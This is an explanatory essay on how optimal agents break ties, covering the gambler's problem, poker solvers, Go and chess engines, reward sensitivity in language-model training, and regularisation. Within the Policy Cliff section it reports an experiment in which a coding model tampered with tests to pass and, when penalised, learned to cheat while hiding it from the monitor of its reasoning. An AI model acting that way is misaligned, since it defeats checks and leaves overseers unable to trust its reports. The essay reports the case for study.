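# Breaking ties between optimal actions: trembling hands, proper equilibrium and ranked objectives

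## When is an optimal agent indifferent, and why are ties common?

Decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) all describe an agent by what it maximises and how it acts. The *objective* is the function the agent is built to maximise, such as a reward, a payoff or a probability of winning. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation that could arise. Game theorists usually call it a *strategy*. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value under the objective, so more than one policy can be optimal. Two or more actions or policies that share the best value form a *tie*, and the agent is *indifferent* between them. A *tie-breaker* is any rule that selects one.

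Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for getting a parcel to an address and 0 for failing, with no penalty for taking longer. Three routes lead there, and the robot is certain to deliver on any of them if it carries out its plan. The ledge route runs beside a drop, where a single slip loses the parcel. On the hall route, it takes two slips to lose it. The vase route is like the hall route, except that the robot breaks a vase on the way, and the reward has no term for vases.

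| Route | Reward if the robot follows its plan | Slips needed to lose the parcel | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 1 | one | intact |
| Hall | 1 | two | intact |
| Vase | 1 | two | broken |

All three routes have value 1, and so does any lottery over them, such as taking the ledge on 70% of trips and the hall on the rest. There are therefore infinitely many optimal policies. Most people would have a view about which route the robot should take, but the objective gives no basis for choosing one.

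Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write $\Pi^*(R,\gamma)$ for the set of policies that are optimal under a reward function $R$ and a discount rate $\gamma$, the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. This set always has at least one member. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that extends this work, notes that all policies are optimal if every state earns the same reward.

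### Several agents

With more than one agent, each agent's best action depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins a penny if the faces match, and the other wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

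Matching pennies is also *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that two-person games of this kind have an equilibrium, as the economist Faruk Gul recounts. The *value* of such a game is the most that the first player can guarantee on average against an opponent who replies as well as possible:

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top U y,$$

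where $U$ is the table of the first player's payoffs and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the two players choose their rows and columns. For matching pennies the value is 0.

A *game tree* describes a game with several moves. Each branching point is a move by a player or by chance, and each endpoint carries the payoffs. In chess, the opening position is the root and every finished game is an endpoint. An *information set* groups the points that a player cannot tell apart. A poker player, for example, acts at the same information set whatever hidden cards the opponent holds. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, define a pure strategy as a function that assigns an action to every information set of the player, including the *off-path* ones, which play never reaches. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024)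 defines an information set as off-path if the equilibrium outcome puts probability zero on it. If the robot always takes the hall, the middle of the ledge is off-path, but a full policy still has to specify what the robot would do there.

### How a program ends up with one policy

Several policies can maximise the same objective, but a program has to output just one. Which one it outputs often depends on a detail of the code that nobody put there to break ties.

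The gambler's problem, a textbook exercise, illustrates this. A gambler bets whole dollars on flips of a biased coin, winning or losing the amount staked, until reaching a target or going broke. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its probability of reaching the target. Suppose the gambler has 3 dollars, wants 8, and loses 60% of flips.

- Staking 3 leads to 6 dollars or to ruin. From 6 dollars the best achievable chance of success is 0.64, so this stake is worth 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256.
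- Staking 1 leads to 4 dollars, where the best chance is 0.4, or to 2 dollars, where it is 0.16. That comes to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.256.

Staking $1 and staking $3 tie exactly, although staking $2 is worse (0.2368). Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain the pattern in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*. When the coin is unfavourable, it is always optimal to stake as much as possible without overshooting the target. But if the gambler's capital, as a fraction of the target, has finitely many binary digits, it is also optimal to stake only the amount that the last digit stands for. Three eighths is 0.011 in binary, and its last digit stands for one eighth of the target, or $1.

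John Weatherwax ran a solver on the gambler's problem several times with small changes to the code. When the program tried the stakes from smallest to largest and switched only for an improvement of more than $10^{-8}$, it produced the textbook's policy. With the threshold at zero it produced a different policy, and reversing the order of the stakes as well produced a third. Reversing the order with the original threshold produced what Weatherwax calls a trivial policy (presumably "stake as much as you can", since that is the first optimal stake the program would try). The threshold matters because computers round, so two values that are equal on paper can differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Without a threshold, this rounding error breaks the tie.

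Learning algorithms also break ties, through their starting point and their updates. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied controllers trained to steer a system towards zero from a few starting states. They chose training states that leave some directions of the state space uncovered, so infinitely many controllers reach the minimum training cost. These controllers issue identical commands on the training states but can differ in any way on the uncovered directions, so their training cost is the same whether they behave well or terribly there.

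The learner used policy gradient, which starts from a controller that does nothing and adjusts it step by step to lower the cost. Razin and colleagues proved that which optimal controller it finds depends on how far the system moves, during training, beyond the directions where it started. If the system moves too little beyond them, the controller learns nothing useful about unseen starting states. In a system they constructed so that it moves far beyond them, the controller can handle those states perfectly. In randomly generated systems, the controller partly extrapolates, at least on average. So the same algorithm can find a good or a useless optimal controller, depending on a property of the system that the training cost does not measure.

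Other learners favour different optimal policies. Actor-critic methods train one component to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) reports that these methods favour optimal policies that spread their probability widely. The analysis covers only fairly simple (linear) settings, and it leaves open whether relying on this built-in bias is better than adding an explicit one. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of language-model training, uses an explicit selection rule that either picks one optimal action or randomises evenly over all of them.

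### Where ties come from

The gambler's objective is all-or-nothing and rewards only the final result, so two quite different ways of playing can tie by giving the same probability of success. Ties are more common when an agent can make success certain. The objective then *saturates*, meaning no policy can beat a probability of 1 and every policy that keeps success certain is optimal, however roundabout. This happens with the robot, and with game-playing programs that give back an advantage in a position they have already won. The vase example is a simpler tie, between options that differ only in something the objective omits.

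Off-path situations produce ties even when the payoffs look sensible. Farina (2024), in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, uses a game called Guess-the-Ace, which Miltersen and Sørensen devised. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards and leaves it face down. Player 1 can end the game at once, with no payment, or offer Player 2 1,000 dollars for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose by making the offer, so in every equilibrium Player 1 quits. Player 2 then never gets to move, and any plan for the guess belongs to some equilibrium, including the plan of saying that the top card *is* the ace of spades. This plan and the opposite guess both earn Player 2 zero when Player 1 plays correctly. If Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, however, saying that the card is the ace of spades is right only one time in 52 and earns less than 20 dollars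 on average, while the opposite guess earns more than 980.

Randomised equilibria depend on another kind of tie. If your opponent in matching pennies shows heads half the time, heads and tails both earn you 0 on average, and so does any mixture of the two. Your own payoff therefore gives you no reason to mix evenly, but the equilibrium requires it to keep your opponent indifferent.

Objectives that average reward over an endless future also have ties, because a policy that wastes its first thousand steps has the same long-run average as one that does not.

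### Are ties just an artefact of round numbers?

All of these examples use tidy payoffs, and it is fair to suspect that the tidiness is doing the work. Draw the rewards at random from a continuous distribution, the objection runs, and exact ties have probability zero. A proof in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* contains a precise version of this, and the idea behind it is short. Describe a policy by its *visit distribution* $f$, a list of how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. If $r$ is the list of rewards, one per state, then the value of the policy is the sum of visits times rewards, $f^\top r$. Two policies with different visit distributions $f$ and $f'$ tie only if

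$$(f - f')^\top r = 0.$$

For a world with three states, the possible rewards fill a three-dimensional space, and the solutions to this equation form a plane in it. A plane has no volume, so a random draw misses it with probability 1. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many such planes, which together still have no volume.

A similar result holds for games in which players see every earlier move, according to a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. If the game tree is finite and the payoffs are *generic*, meaning outside a negligible set like the planes above, the game has exactly one *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree.

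The mathematics is correct, but the first theorem is about visit distributions, and different policies can have the same one. If two policies differ only in states that the agent never visits from its starting point, then $f$ and $f'$ are the same list, $f - f'$ is zero, and the policies tie under every $r$. Something similar happens in Govindan and Wilson's setting. With generic payoffs, a game tree has finitely many equilibrium *outcomes* (probability distributions over the endpoints), but a connected set of equilibria can share a single outcome. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) describes the practical problem this causes. Players can do anything at information sets of probability zero without disturbing the equilibrium, and the resulting continuum of equilibria prevents the paper's algorithm from converging unless every branch keeps some small probability.

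If the prize in Guess-the-Ace is 1,003.17 dollars and Player 1 gets two cents for quitting, Player 1 still quits and Player 2's guesses are still tied. In a table of the game with Player 1's choices as rows and Player 2's as columns, the "quit" row has the same entry in every column, because the guess never comes into play. The shape of the tree causes this equality, so no choice of payoffs at the endpoints can remove it. *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* uses a notion of genericity from the study of dynamics to make the related argument that games given as tables almost always behave generically, while game trees in general do not.

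A defender of the objection could require an agent to be optimal from every state, including those it never expects to reach. For a single agent, or for players who see every move, this restores uniqueness under generic payoffs. But the requirement goes beyond doing as well as possible from the start, so it is already a tie-breaker and needs its own justification. It also has little effect when players hide information from one another, because the game tree may then have few or no self-contained parts smaller than the whole game. In Guess-the-Ace, the shuffle comes first and neither player sees the card, so there are no such parts, and subgame perfection does not rule out the silly guess.

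Randomness can settle off-path play if it enters through private payoff shocks. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add independent random shocks to each player's payoff at every endpoint. As in earlier work by John Harsanyi, players know only their own shocks. The shocks must also have a wide enough range. A large enough shock can make an otherwise foolish action worth taking, and an opponent who cannot see the shock then has to prepare for that action. This breaks the tie because the branch is no longer off-path.

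The ties in randomised equilibria also remain when payoffs change. If the prize for matching on heads rises from 1 penny to 1.1, the opponent's equilibrium frequency of heads drops from 50% to about 48.8%, which makes the matching player exactly indifferent again.

The remaining ties, like the robot's, are between policies that visit different states. The theorem does count against these, but it assumes that the reward is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. People write objectives by hand and like simple ones. Turner and colleagues, for example, illustrate their definitions with rewards of 1 at a single state and 0 everywhere else. The rewards that produce ties can have probability zero under a continuous distribution and still include many of the objectives people write.

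Suppose, though, that someone did add a tiny random bonus to each of the robot's routes, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. This would break the tie, but one time in three the ledge would get the largest bonus, and the robot would then take the ledge on every trip.

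## What do game-playing programs do when several moves are equally good?

Poker, Go and chess programs have all made moves that a beginner would question but that were optimal under the programs' objectives. In poker, this tends to happen after an opponent's error. In Go and chess, it happens in positions so good that most moves win.

### Poker strategies that return gifts

In 1994, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel published a fast way to solve two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. It uses *linear programming*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums. Older methods turned the game tree into a table with a row for every complete strategy. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Avi Pfeffer count $3^n$ strategies for the first player in a simplified poker game with $n$ cards, so the table is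 too large to use with even a modest deck. The new method has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, and there are never more of these sequences than points in the tree. Koller and Pfeffer built the method into a system called Gala, and poker researchers later used it on games with millions of information sets.

The method finds a strategy with the best possible worst case, but Koller and Pfeffer noticed while working with the Gala system that such a strategy may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In their 1997 example, which Miltersen and Sørensen quote in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (2007), a player is sure of winning 1 dollar against a perfect opponent. The opponent then blunders, and the player could win 10,000 dollars at once. An optimal strategy may pass this up and play on for the 1 dollar.

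*Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) reduces the problem to two tiny trees, in which all payoffs go from Player 2 to Player 1.

- **The declined gift.** Player 2 moves first and can either end the game at 0 or let Player 1 move. Player 1 then chooses up, for 0, or down, for 1. Player 2 should end the game. If Player 2 fails to, going up throws away a payoff of 1, yet the plan of going up belongs to an equilibrium.
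- **The missed chance.** Player 1 moves first. Up ends the game at 0, and down lets Player 2 choose between 0 and 1. Player 2 should choose 0, so up and down both guarantee 0, but only down earns 1 if Player 2 errs. Going up still belongs to an equilibrium.

Let $d$ be the probability that Player 1 goes down, and $v$ the payoff that Player 1 can guarantee. Both trees lead to the same linear program:

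$$\max v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le 0, \quad v \le d, \quad 0 \le d \le 1.$$

Player 2's correct move gives the constraint $v \le 0$, and the mistake gives $v \le d$. The best $v$ is therefore 0, which every $d$ from 0 to 1 achieves. Raising $d$ loosens the second constraint, but the first still limits $v$ to 0, so going down more often doesn't improve the program's optimum. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, stops at a corner of the region allowed by the constraints. Here it returns "always up" or "always down", depending on details such as where it starts.

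Going up is *weakly dominated* in both trees, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. When players see every move, a program can solve the tree backwards from its endpoints. This avoids the declined gift because the program works out Player 1's choice separately, and a simple tie-breaking rule prevents the missed chance. Miltersen and Sørensen point out that these techniques do not carry over to games with hidden information. They also describe a version of matching pennies in which a foolish reply to a gift remains possible even when weakly dominated strategies are ruled out.

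Alex Selby found essentially the same flaw in a larger game, as Miltersen and Sørensen recount in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. Selby had solved a variant of two-player hold'em poker in which all the betting takes place before the shared cards appear. Hankin (1999) posted the solution to an online group as *Optimal heads-up preflop holdem*, and Selby joined the thread to explain it. In one entry, a player holds a pair of kings and the opponent has opened by just calling. Under the solution, the player should raise, raise again if the opponent raises back, and plan on a third raise 1.9% of the time. Selby noted "a small amount of freedom" in this figure, because the opponent should not be calling and then raising so persistently.

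Selby also wrote that optimal strategies usually exploit some mistakes but not all, because they must remain unexploitable. In scissors-paper-stone, Selby's example, choosing each option a third of the time earns 0 on average against everyone, including someone who always plays stone. Any strategy that profits from the stone player can itself be beaten. But in Miltersen and Sørensen's two trees, going down is exactly as safe as going up, so a player who goes up gives up a possible gain without becoming any safer.

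The foolish choice can also come up when both players follow the computed strategies. Miltersen and Sørensen used Gambit, a game theory program, to solve a poker game played with an ace, a king and a queen. Each player puts in 1 dollar and receives one card, and a bet or a raise costs another dollar. In the branch they examine, Player 1 has the ace and checks (declines to bet). Player 2 has the queen and bluffs by betting, which the solution prescribes a third of the time. Player 1 knows the ace is the best card, but only calls. Calling wins 2 dollars. Raising wins 2 if Player 2 folds and 3 if Player 2 calls, so raising weakly dominates calling. Calling and raising tie in the solution because a sensible opponent would always fold the queen to a raise.

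### Go programs that win by half a point

A game of Go ends with a count of points, but a win by half a point is as good as a win by fifty. A program trained only on wins and losses therefore treats all moves that keep a safe win as equally good. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played endgame moves that gave up points. Leela Zero, a similar open-source program, often let a comfortable lead shrink to a narrow win. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) trace this behaviour to the reward, which is the same for every win. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, can therefore play moves that are poor for the score.

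A slack move can be strictly better than the alternatives, not just tied with them. For example, a program that is ahead may give up five points to close off the opponent's last chance of a comeback, raising its probability of winning from 99% to 99.5%. A reader cannot tell from the game record alone whether a slack move was a sensible precaution or an arbitrary choice.

Maximising points instead creates a worse problem, because the program would give up a certain win by 1 point for a gamble that wins by 20 points 60% of the time and loses by 5 otherwise. The gamble averages 10 points. Older Go programs estimated positions by playing out many random games, and those that maximised the chance of winning beat those that maximised points.

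Programmers therefore looked for ways to make points matter without making them the goal. One early remedy was *dynamic komi*. Komi is the number of points White receives for moving second. If the program is far ahead, its search adds imaginary komi to the opponent's score, so that only a larger win counts. Moves that all won before now have different chances of success, so the program can rank them. If it is far behind, for example in a handicap game, the reverse adjustment distinguishes between moves that would otherwise all look lost. The adjustment has to be modest, because a program that tries to win by 30 points may risk losing the actual game.

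KataGo, an open-source program first released in 2019, maximises the sum of a win/loss term and a score term, as its developer, lightvector, explains in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. The win/loss term dominates, but the score can decide between moves with similar chances of winning. Because KataGo trades winning chances against score, the score term does more than break ties. If each point were worth 0.001 and a win were worth 1, KataGo would give up as much as 2 percentage points of winning probability to gain 20 points.

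### Chess engines that shuffle

Chess has no score to run up, so a program that is indifferent between winning moves tends to wander. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, became known for shuffling its pieces back and forth in won positions. The way such programs search explains which of the tied moves they choose. AlphaZero-type programs repeatedly explore the move $c$ with the highest value of

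$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average result predicted after the move, $P(c)$ is the neural network's initial preference for it, $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total of these counts, and $k$ is a constant. If $V$ is the same for every move, the search keeps the last term roughly equal across moves, so the visits end up roughly proportional to $P(c)$. A program that plays its most-visited move will then play the move its network favoured before the search. The network learns its preferences from earlier searches, so an arbitrary preference can persist through training.

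A 2019 post in the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* attributed the problem to giving every winning line the same value, and suggested a bonus of around a thousandth of a point for shorter wins. In May 2020 the developers added a *moves-left* output, which predicts how long the game will last. The release notes, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), list four potential uses. The program could reduce shuffling by choosing the shorter route to a win during play, and by doing the same in training games so that the network learns not to shuffle. The prediction could also improve time management and be shown to human users.

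Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. According to its *Engine parameters*, the moves-left bonus is at most 0.03 by default and applies only if the rating is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Ignoring draws, 0.03 equals 1.5 percentage points of winning probability, so a quick win can outrank a slow one that is slightly safer. A forum post titled *The new MLH settings* recommends a much stronger bonus, with a maximum of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.3, and says that an engine indifferent between moves in a won endgame can often fail to win. It gives no match results to support those numbers. Leela also used moves-left settings when it played the engine Stockfish in the 2024 final of TCEC, a computer chess championship.

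In chess endgames with up to seven pieces, programs can look up exact solutions in *tablebases* (Haque, 2021). The simplest tablebases list each position only as a win, draw or loss, which is not enough to ensure that a program wins. With a king and rook against a bare king, almost every move keeps the position winning, so an engine that only checks for "win" can move the rook back and forth until each side has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The opponent can then claim a draw.

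A distance-to-mate table breaks the tie by listing how many moves the win takes with best play. An engine that always picks the move with the smallest number gets closer to mate each turn. But these tables usually don't account for the 50-move rule, so in a few long endgames the game can be drawn before the fastest mate is reached. Another kind of table lists the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win. This accounts for the rule, but it can lead an engine to give away a piece just to restart the count.

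Conventional engines such as Stockfish have a similar tie-breaker in the search itself. When they find several forced mates, they score the quickest one highest. This works only once the search has found a mate, and a won position may still be many moves from mate.

### Exact ties and near-ties

A tablebase reveals exact ties, but Leela and KataGo work with estimates. Two moves that both look 99% winning may differ in ways the search has not yet detected. Suppose one move really wins 99% of the time and another 98.5%, and a program tests each with 1,000 independent random playouts. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about half a percentage point, as large as the true difference, so the program would rank the worse move first about one time in six. With 16,000 playouts for each move, it would almost never make that mistake.

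More searching can therefore settle a near-tie, but not an exact tie. In a program that works with noisy estimates, a tie-breaking rule that applies only when two values are exactly equal would almost never be used. KataGo and Leela avoid this problem with small bonuses that can outweigh small differences in value, although some of those differences will be real rather than noise.

Errors in a neural network are harder to remove than noise from random playouts, because the network can evaluate a family of related positions wrongly in the same way. In February 2026, KataGo's published opening books for the small 9×9 board grew by around 70%. The extra analysis changed the assessment of some lines from drawn to won or lost, and of others from won or lost to drawn. Earlier analysis, using a much stronger search than any program could run during a game, had rated the moves leading into those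 lines as equal.

### When does the choice matter?

A program that calculates exactly and carries out its plan to the end gets at least the value of the game, whichever optimal strategy it follows. It still wins the 1 dollar if it declines the 10,000 dollars, and in Go a win by half a point counts the same as a win by more.

Against fallible opponents, though, a program can do better than the game's value, and some optimal strategies give the opponent more chances to make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting for this called *contempt*. The user enters each side's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, and the engine adjusts its evaluations for the gap. A position that is drawn between equals can then be worth more to the stronger side if it is difficult to defend. This goes beyond breaking ties,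 because the engine may now choose a move that would be worse against a perfect opponent.

The greatest danger is a mistaken evaluation. A Go program that has let a 20-point lead shrink to half a point loses if it has misjudged a single corner by one point. It would still have won with the larger lead. The delivery robot's ledge route has the same weakness, since it is as good as the hall only if nothing goes wrong.

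One attack on KataGo exploited a mistake about the rules. The opponent left a few doomed stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed, which allowed the game to end. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, and KataGo evaluated the position as if they would be removed. In that case, passing would have led to the same score as capturing the stones first. But the rules used for the match left the stones on the board, and the empty area around them counted for neither side, so KataGo lost. Capturing the stones first would have won under either set of rules.

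## Why can a tiny change in reward flip an optimal policy, and does regularisation help?

Suppose an agent has two actions, A worth 1 and B worth 1 + δ, where δ is a small number that can be negative. If δ is −0.001, the only optimal policy is always to take A. If δ is 0.001, it is always to take B. At δ = 0 the two actions tie and any mixture is optimal. The best achievable reward hardly changes over this range, since it is

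$$\max(1,\, 1+\delta),$$

which stays at 1 until δ passes zero and then rises to 1.001.

Berge's maximum theorem (1959) covers the general case. If the value of each action varies continuously with the reward, and the set of available actions is fixed and compact (as any finite set is), then the best value also varies continuously. The set of optimal actions is only *upper hemicontinuous*, so an action that is optimal for a sequence of rewards approaching a limit is also optimal at the limit. A tiny change in reward therefore cannot make a clearly worse action optimal, but it can stop an action that was tied for best from being optimal.

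No tie-breaking rule at δ = 0 removes the jump. If the agent takes A whenever the actions tie, its probability of taking B jumps from 0 to 1 as δ becomes positive. If it tosses a coin instead, the probability jumps twice, from 0 to one half at δ = 0 and then to 1 as δ becomes positive.

The jump makes little difference to the reward, because an agent that stays with A when B is worth 1.001 loses only 0.001. It matters when the actions differ in something the reward leaves out, as the delivery robot's routes do.

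### Ties in language-model training

Xingcheng Xu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied this reasoning to language models in *The Policy Cliff*, published in July 2025. In Xu's setting, the state is the text so far and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, and the discount rate γ is below 1. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward for choosing token $a$ after text $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Xu begins with a standard result, that these values are stable:

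$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q^*_{R_1}-Q^*_{R_2}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\left|R_1-R_2\right|.$$

With γ = 0.99, changing every reward by at most 0.001 changes the values by at most 0.1. The best token is therefore sure to remain the best if its value exceeds the next-best token's by more than 0.2, but it may not if the gap is smaller.

If several tokens tie exactly, Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make any chosen one of them the unique optimum. The proof works backwards. It raises the value of the chosen token by ε, leaves the other tied tokens alone, and calculates which reward function would produce the new values:

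$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Policies that randomise evenly over the tied tokens jump as well. With ten tied tokens, the change moves 90% of the probability onto one of them.

The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that a typical edit to a reward model is one, or that training would then reach the new optimum. Xu acknowledges that the analysis concerns true optimal policies and leaves out training dynamics.

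The same mathematics can also be useful. If a reward counts only correctness, a small bonus for the requested format or a small penalty for length can select among the correct answers, and Xu expects behaviour to switch abruptly to the new style rather than gradually. One of Xu's examples is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and deducts 0.0003 for every token by which the response misses a requested length. Models trained this way learned to control the length of their responses and were more accurate than a baseline that enforced a hard token limit. But this penalty does more than break ties. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens receives 0.7, while answers of the right length that are correct 75% of the time average 0.75.

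Most of the evidence in *The Policy Cliff* is reinterpreted from other people's experiments. In one, OpenAI trained versions of o3-mini on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat by tampering with the tests rose to nearly 80%. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu reads this as a jump between policies, but concedes that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. In another experiment, training for correct reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of responses that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. A reward that ignores the constraints could explain this drop without any discontinuity.

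Xu's own test is closer to the theory. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. A second run used a slightly modified safety reward model, and a third left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify. Both changes shifted scores considerably on safety and values benchmarks. However, Xu reports no repeat runs with identical settings in the main text, and notes elsewhere that sampling noise makes training results vary from run to run. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a policy cliff from ordinary variation.

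### When many different answers pass

Ties are hardest to avoid when the reward is pass or fail. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every probability distribution over correct answers gets the maximum expected reward of 1, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different ones.

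In practice, training tends to settle on a few. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace this to the way the model learns from its own samples. At each step it produces a batch of $K$ answers, and the correct ones become more likely. If correct answer $y_1$ is more common than correct answer $y_2$, it appears more often in the batch and receives more reinforcement, which widens the gap. In their analysis, the expected change in the log of the ratio between the two probabilities is proportional to

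$$K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big).$$

An answer with probability far below $1/K$ will usually be missing from a batch of $K$ samples. With 16 samples, an answer with probability 1% appears in only about 15% of batches. In a small simulation where all answers started equally likely, chance differences in the first samples led training to converge on an arbitrary answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the objective itself causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse. Lochab and colleagues say that the objective doesn't favour any one of the equally rewarded policies, and that the training process determines which one is learned. I think the two accounts are compatible if we distinguish maximising as a goal from maximising as a training method.

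All correct answers are equally good under the objective. But gradient ascent on a softmax policy, a common method, raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. As long as the model still makes mistakes, correct answers that are already more likely gain probability relative to the other correct answers.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the effect with problems whose checker also identifies *which* solution the model found, such as a particular colouring of a graph. They compared the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B before and after training, using three training methods in five domains. The variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way, and one of the training methods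 cut this to as few as 22.

Leading commercial models also give little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and was right every time, but it gave only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem on average. The researchers tested only the finished models, so we can't tell from this result how much of the lack of variety came from pass/fail training.

### How regularisation breaks a tie

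*Regularisation* adds a term to the objective that favours some policies whatever the reward. Two kinds are common in reinforcement learning. An *entropy bonus* rewards randomness, measured by

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

which is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that spreads its probability evenly. A *reference penalty* charges the agent for departing from a given policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in language-model training is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

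$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

which is zero only when the two policies are the same.

For a single decision, the best policy under a reference penalty follows from a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Maximise the expected value minus the penalty, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

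$$Q(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

where λ is the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\beta}}.$$

*Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that this optimum is unique because the regularised objective is strictly concave. With an entropy bonus of strength β, the reference probabilities drop out and leave the *softmax* form, in which $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$. When there are several decisions, $Q(a)$ also includes the bonuses or penalties that the agent will receive later. Game theorists use the same softmax form to model error-prone players in quantal response equilibrium.

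In the two-action example, softmax takes B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\delta/\beta})$:

| Strength β | Probability of B at δ = −0.01 | At δ = 0 | At δ = +0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |
| none | 0 | anything | 1 |

At β = 0.1, a change in reward that would flip the unregularised policy moves the regularised one by only five percentage points. At β = 0.001, the policy is still continuous in the reward, but the same change flips it almost completely. Regularisation smooths out only differences in value that are small compared with β.

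*The Policy Cliff* proves that, with an entropy bonus, the share of probability that moves at any state is at most the largest change in reward divided by 2β(1 − γ). For the single decision above, where γ is 0, a change of 0.02 at β = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.1, compared with an actual movement of 0.05. For a long task with γ = 0.99, the same change and β give a bound of 10, but a share of probability can never exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for many long tasks unless the bonus is strong or the change in reward is tiny.

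The drawback of a strong bonus is that the agent keeps taking actions it rates as worse. Suppose one answer is worth 1, a thousand wrong answers are worth 0.5 each, and β is 0.1. Each wrong answer gets less than 1% of the right answer's weight, but together they outweigh it, so the agent gives the right answer only 13% of the time.

### What remains as regularisation weakens

A natural choice is to make β very small, so that the regulariser breaks ties and does little else. For a single decision, the formula then tends to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, whose probabilities under the reference model are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. As β shrinks, their probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are the original values rescaled to add to 1. With an entropy bonus, each of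 the three would approach one third.

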